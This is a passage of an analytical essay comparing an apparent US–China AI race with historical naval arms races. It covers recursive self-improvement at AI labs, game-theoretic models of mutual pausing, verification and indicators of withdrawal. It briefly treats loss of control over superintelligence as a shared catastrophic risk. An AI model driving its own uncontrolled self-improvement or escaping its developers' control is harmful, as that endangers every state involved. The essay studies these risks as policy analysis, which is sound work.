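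Leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Both depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that is hard to write down. AI methods spread quickly, but the best AI chips come from factories that few countries can copy. A country can therefore stay only months behind in models for years while having a fifth of its rival's computing power.

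A leader's offer to freeze the balance still looks self-serving to its rival, as Beijing's reaction to Amodei's proposal showed. The American offer that succeeded at Washington in 1921 included giving up new ships already under construction. An American offer on AI would probably also have to include a concession, such as letting China close part of the gap while American laboratories waited.

### What is different about AI

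A battleship is useful only for war, so a government that stopped building battleships saved money without giving up civilian benefits. A country that left the frontier of AI could lose economic growth as well as military strength, though it could still use AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a country might gain from advanced AI by spreading it through the economy, whether or not it was the first to build it, and therefore separates the pursuit of a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. A government could give up the race and keep pursuing the advantage, and outsiders might not notice.

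Companies make stopping harder too. Before 1914 private shipyards built many warships, but governments were the customers and could end a build-up by cancelling orders. AI companies have millions of other customers, so a government that wanted to stop AI development would have to ban it. Companies also set their own targets. OpenAI, not the United States government, chose March 2028 as the date for its AI researcher, and the company says it is making "strong progress" towards that goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

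The difficulty of measuring AI capabilities may matter most when a state is deciding whether to withdraw from a race. France and Germany could count British ships and see that they were losing. A government that can't measure the gap may keep racing long after it has lost, or give up when it is nearly level. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might go to war unaware that a hidden cyberattack had weakened it, so both sides would expect to win.

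Experts disagree about whether going faster would reduce this uncertainty. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because competition leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and the leading laboratories have been becoming less open.

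### Can a lead in AI sustain itself?

Huntington thought races in new weapons tend towards parity because each new weapon gives the rivals a fresh start. That reasoning fails if one generation of a technology helps its owner build the next one sooner. AI models, unlike battleships, now do much of the work of developing their successors.

The best evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the report METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain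 about that share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not sure.

The effect on a rival depends on whether the rival speeds up too. Suppose a challenger follows the same path as the leader six months later. The gap in ability is then whatever the leader achieved in the last six months, which is half a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles for both, the gap grows to a full year's worth, measured at the old pace, and stays there. If only the leader speeds up, the gap after one year at METR's central estimate is a year and a half's worth, and it keeps growing.

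The worst case for the challenger is a speed-up that keeps growing. If the leader's pace doubled every six months, the gap in capability would also double every six months, even if the challenger was never more than six months behind. The challenger could then not reach parity in the ordinary sense unless it found a way to jump ahead.

Some of METR's findings support this possibility. Three of the models behind the speed-up finished training at Anthropic between July and October and had not been released, according to The Indian Express. Rivals cannot distil a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who explained that publishing the causes risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".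 A challenger short of chips can also run fewer copies of its models as researchers, so it might get less help from a model of the same quality.

Forecasters had underestimated the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors.

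Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They argue that such a lead would require exponential returns, while diminishing returns are normal in technology. They expect hardware and electricity to eventually limit progress, and competitors to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But if a challenger merely matches the leader's pace, the gap stays the same. It closes only if the leader slows down, so their argument depends on diminishing returns.

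METR's report also gives reasons for caution. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, since helping one person work faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant.

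Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. DeepSeek matched this kind of model in four months, so the acceleration spread quickly. Faster use of AI in research could spread in the same way, since Chinese laboratories also have capable models.

METR has shown that one company doubled its pace, which is enough to widen a gap but not to make it grow without limit. Huntington's parity rule would fail if the speed-up kept rising and the leader kept its best models private. The leader already keeps them private for months at a time, but one year of data from one company can't show whether the speed-up will keep rising.

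A growing lead might also not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead would have to come as a sudden leap, because other states could keep rough parity if military ability improved gradually, and that it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, who developed the arming model, argues in the RAND collection that even AGI could not defeat a nuclear deterrent. A state with nuclear weapons can use decoys, keep its systems off networks and move its weapons at random, and its rival could never test a disarming strike in advance. If Fearon is right, China could lose the AI race and still be able to retaliate. It would then be in the position of the states that withdrew from earlier races, which did not expect the winner to attack them.

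### Is it an arms race at all?

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, accepts that many people are building AI as fast as they can. But *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) denies that this makes it an arms race in the sense that matters, a situation where going fast is the best selfish choice. People can race even when it is not in their interest. Grace compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and other cities' hauling is a poor reason to join in.

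Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because AI has no finish line. One country may gain a temporary advantage, but its discoveries leak. It could make the advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They also think the word is harmful because it makes ordinary safety rules look like a handicap and can bring about the contest it describes.

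These are good arguments against the idea of winning, but the contest could still be an arms race in Huntington's sense. Naval races had no finish line either, and a race can be a mistake for one or both sides, as the naval race probably was for Germany. Part of the AI contest meets Huntington's definition, since Washington restricts chips because of China and Beijing pays for domestic chips because of the restrictions. Much of it doesn't, because the companies would compete with their domestic rivals even if the other country stopped.

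Another reply is that Grace is right about the danger, but that it doesn't lead to restraint. If a rival city is certain to pull in its horse, and the soldiers inside would sack both cities, leaving your own horse outside does not protect you. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument formally. If a catastrophe would hurt every player alike, the harm counts equally against racing and holding back, so it cancels out of each racer's decision.

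### Models of when states would stop

A small example shows when that reply works. Suppose winning a race to superintelligence is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. If both states pause, each expects half the benefit. If either races, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by C.

If the rival races, a state that also races has an even chance of winning, worth 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, minus the expected harm from catastrophe, 0.15C, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. If the state pauses, it gains nothing and bears the same 0.15C, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. If the rival pauses, a state that races gets 0.85 − 0.15C, while one that also pauses gets 0.5. Pausing is then better if C is more than about 2.3.

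Below 2.3, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give its owner military dominance must also believe that rivals might attack before it was finished, and that losing control of it would threaten its own developer. The assumptions behind the case for racing therefore make a race extremely dangerous, and rational states would prefer verifiable mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the risks themselves.

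The harm from a catastrophe, C, no longer cancels out if a second racer makes the catastrophe more likely. Suppose the risk is 15 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two. When the rival races, joining in is worth 0.4 − 0.2C and pausing is worth −0.15C, so a government that puts C above 8 would still pause.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model cases of this kind, also using a 15 per cent risk, and add a capability gap between the two states. They find that racing is most tempting when the states are nearly level. Under one set of conditions, the leader pauses because it is likely to win and fears a disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. None of Huntington's races went that way, and the weaker side usually gives up. A smaller reward for coming first makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as does moderate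 uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They also argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is provably safe, though public fear matters in the model only if governments share it.

Some models concern what rivals know about each other. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states of different ability compete to build a dangerous technology. Each chooses how much performance to give up for safety, and full safety requires giving up one unit. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both states. The loser gets a share of the benefit that depends on how hostile the two states are.

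In the model's extreme case, where the smallest lead in performance decides the race and each side knows the other's ability, the leader's safety level is the gap in ability divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 11 per cent, so the chance of disaster is 89 per cent. A gap of 0.45 raises the safety level to 50 per cent, and a gap of 0.9 or more gives complete safety. The leader takes as much care as it can while staying just ahead, so it can take very little when its rival is close.

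Learning about a rival can therefore lead states to compete less if they find that they are far apart, or to cut safety to win if they find that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer than secrecy unless small leads are nearly decisive. Their examples include the Soviet launch of Sputnik, which led Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had given low priority. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990, and its rivals did not start a race because they did not know how far behind they were.

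The historical record fits only part of this model. The Soviet Union knew in 1962 that it was far behind in missiles, and it responded by building them faster. The model can't produce that response because it fixes both the loser's payoff and each state's ability, so a state that is behind can't decide to invest more.

It still helps with China, whose position depends on the measure. The small gap in models would encourage China to hurry, while the large gap in computing power would encourage it to settle for less. The measure that Chinese leaders watch could matter as much as the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety choices affect the outcome. They probably do with AI, since both countries' systems will be in use no matter which country is ahead.

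Agreements also have weaknesses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to pace their work but can see each other's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay between building a model and releasing it, the bigger the lead a company can gain by cheating before anyone responds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but leaves the final stage, when one side could break out, unstable.

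Katzke and Futerman think verification is possible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, put AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because AI's civilian and military uses are often identical and inspectors would have to see a state's economic and military secrets. METR's findings support Vaynman and Volpe. Anthropic doubled its pace without adding training compute any faster, so an inspector who only counted chips would have missed the speed-up.

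### Signs that a programme has changed its goal

In past races, declarations such as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were poor evidence. The best signs of withdrawal were actions that required a sacrifice and that outsiders could check, such as Germany laying down fewer capital ships. The table lists possible equivalents for AI.

| What to watch | Suggests a higher goal | Suggests a lower goal or withdrawal | Why it can mislead |
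|---|---|---|---|
| China's computing power as a share of America's | Share rises for several years | Share falls while Beijing could afford more | American export controls also change the share |
| Open publication of Chinese models' weights | Government orders the best laboratories to stop | Publication continues as American models pull ahead | Companies may stop publishing to earn more money |
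| Chinese state spending | A few very large training sites | Factories, devices and cheap models | A shortage of chips can force the same choice |
| China's response to American chip sales | Its companies may buy all they can | Government turns chips away to protect domestic makers | It may buy now and replace them later |
| American rules | Tighter chip controls and no limits on its own laboratories | Limits that bind American laboratories whatever China does | Companies may slow down for lack of money |
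| Delay before companies release finished models | Delay grows and outsiders learn less | Delay shrinks or independent evaluators gain access | Safety testing also causes delay |

The ratio of Chinese to American computing power deserves the most weight because it is the closest equivalent to a count of battleships, but growth alone is a poor guide. If China doubled its computing power every year while the United States multiplied its own by 2.5, China would have four times as much after two years, but its total would have fallen from 21 to 13 per cent of the American one. News reports would describe a huge Chinese build-up, although China might be withdrawing from the race.

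A falling Chinese share would be stronger evidence of withdrawal if it came with a condition that accompanied earlier withdrawals, such as a new leader or a more urgent use for the money. Without one, the more likely explanation is that China could not get the chips. The clearest test would be how China responded if Washington relaxed its controls. The government would let its companies buy chips and build with them if it still wanted to compete at the frontier, but would have little reason to change its spending if it had settled for using AI widely.

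Outsiders can't easily tell when a laboratory is using AI to do AI research, because this requires no new buildings. METR found the speed-up only after eleven weeks inside the company, with interviews and data on unreleased models. Neither government has that kind of access to the other country's laboratories. Independent evaluators in both countries could provide some of it. Similar evaluators might have shown the Allies in 1942 that Germany had stopped pursuing an atomic bomb. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, though, each country would have more reason to hurry if evaluators reported that the two were nearly level.
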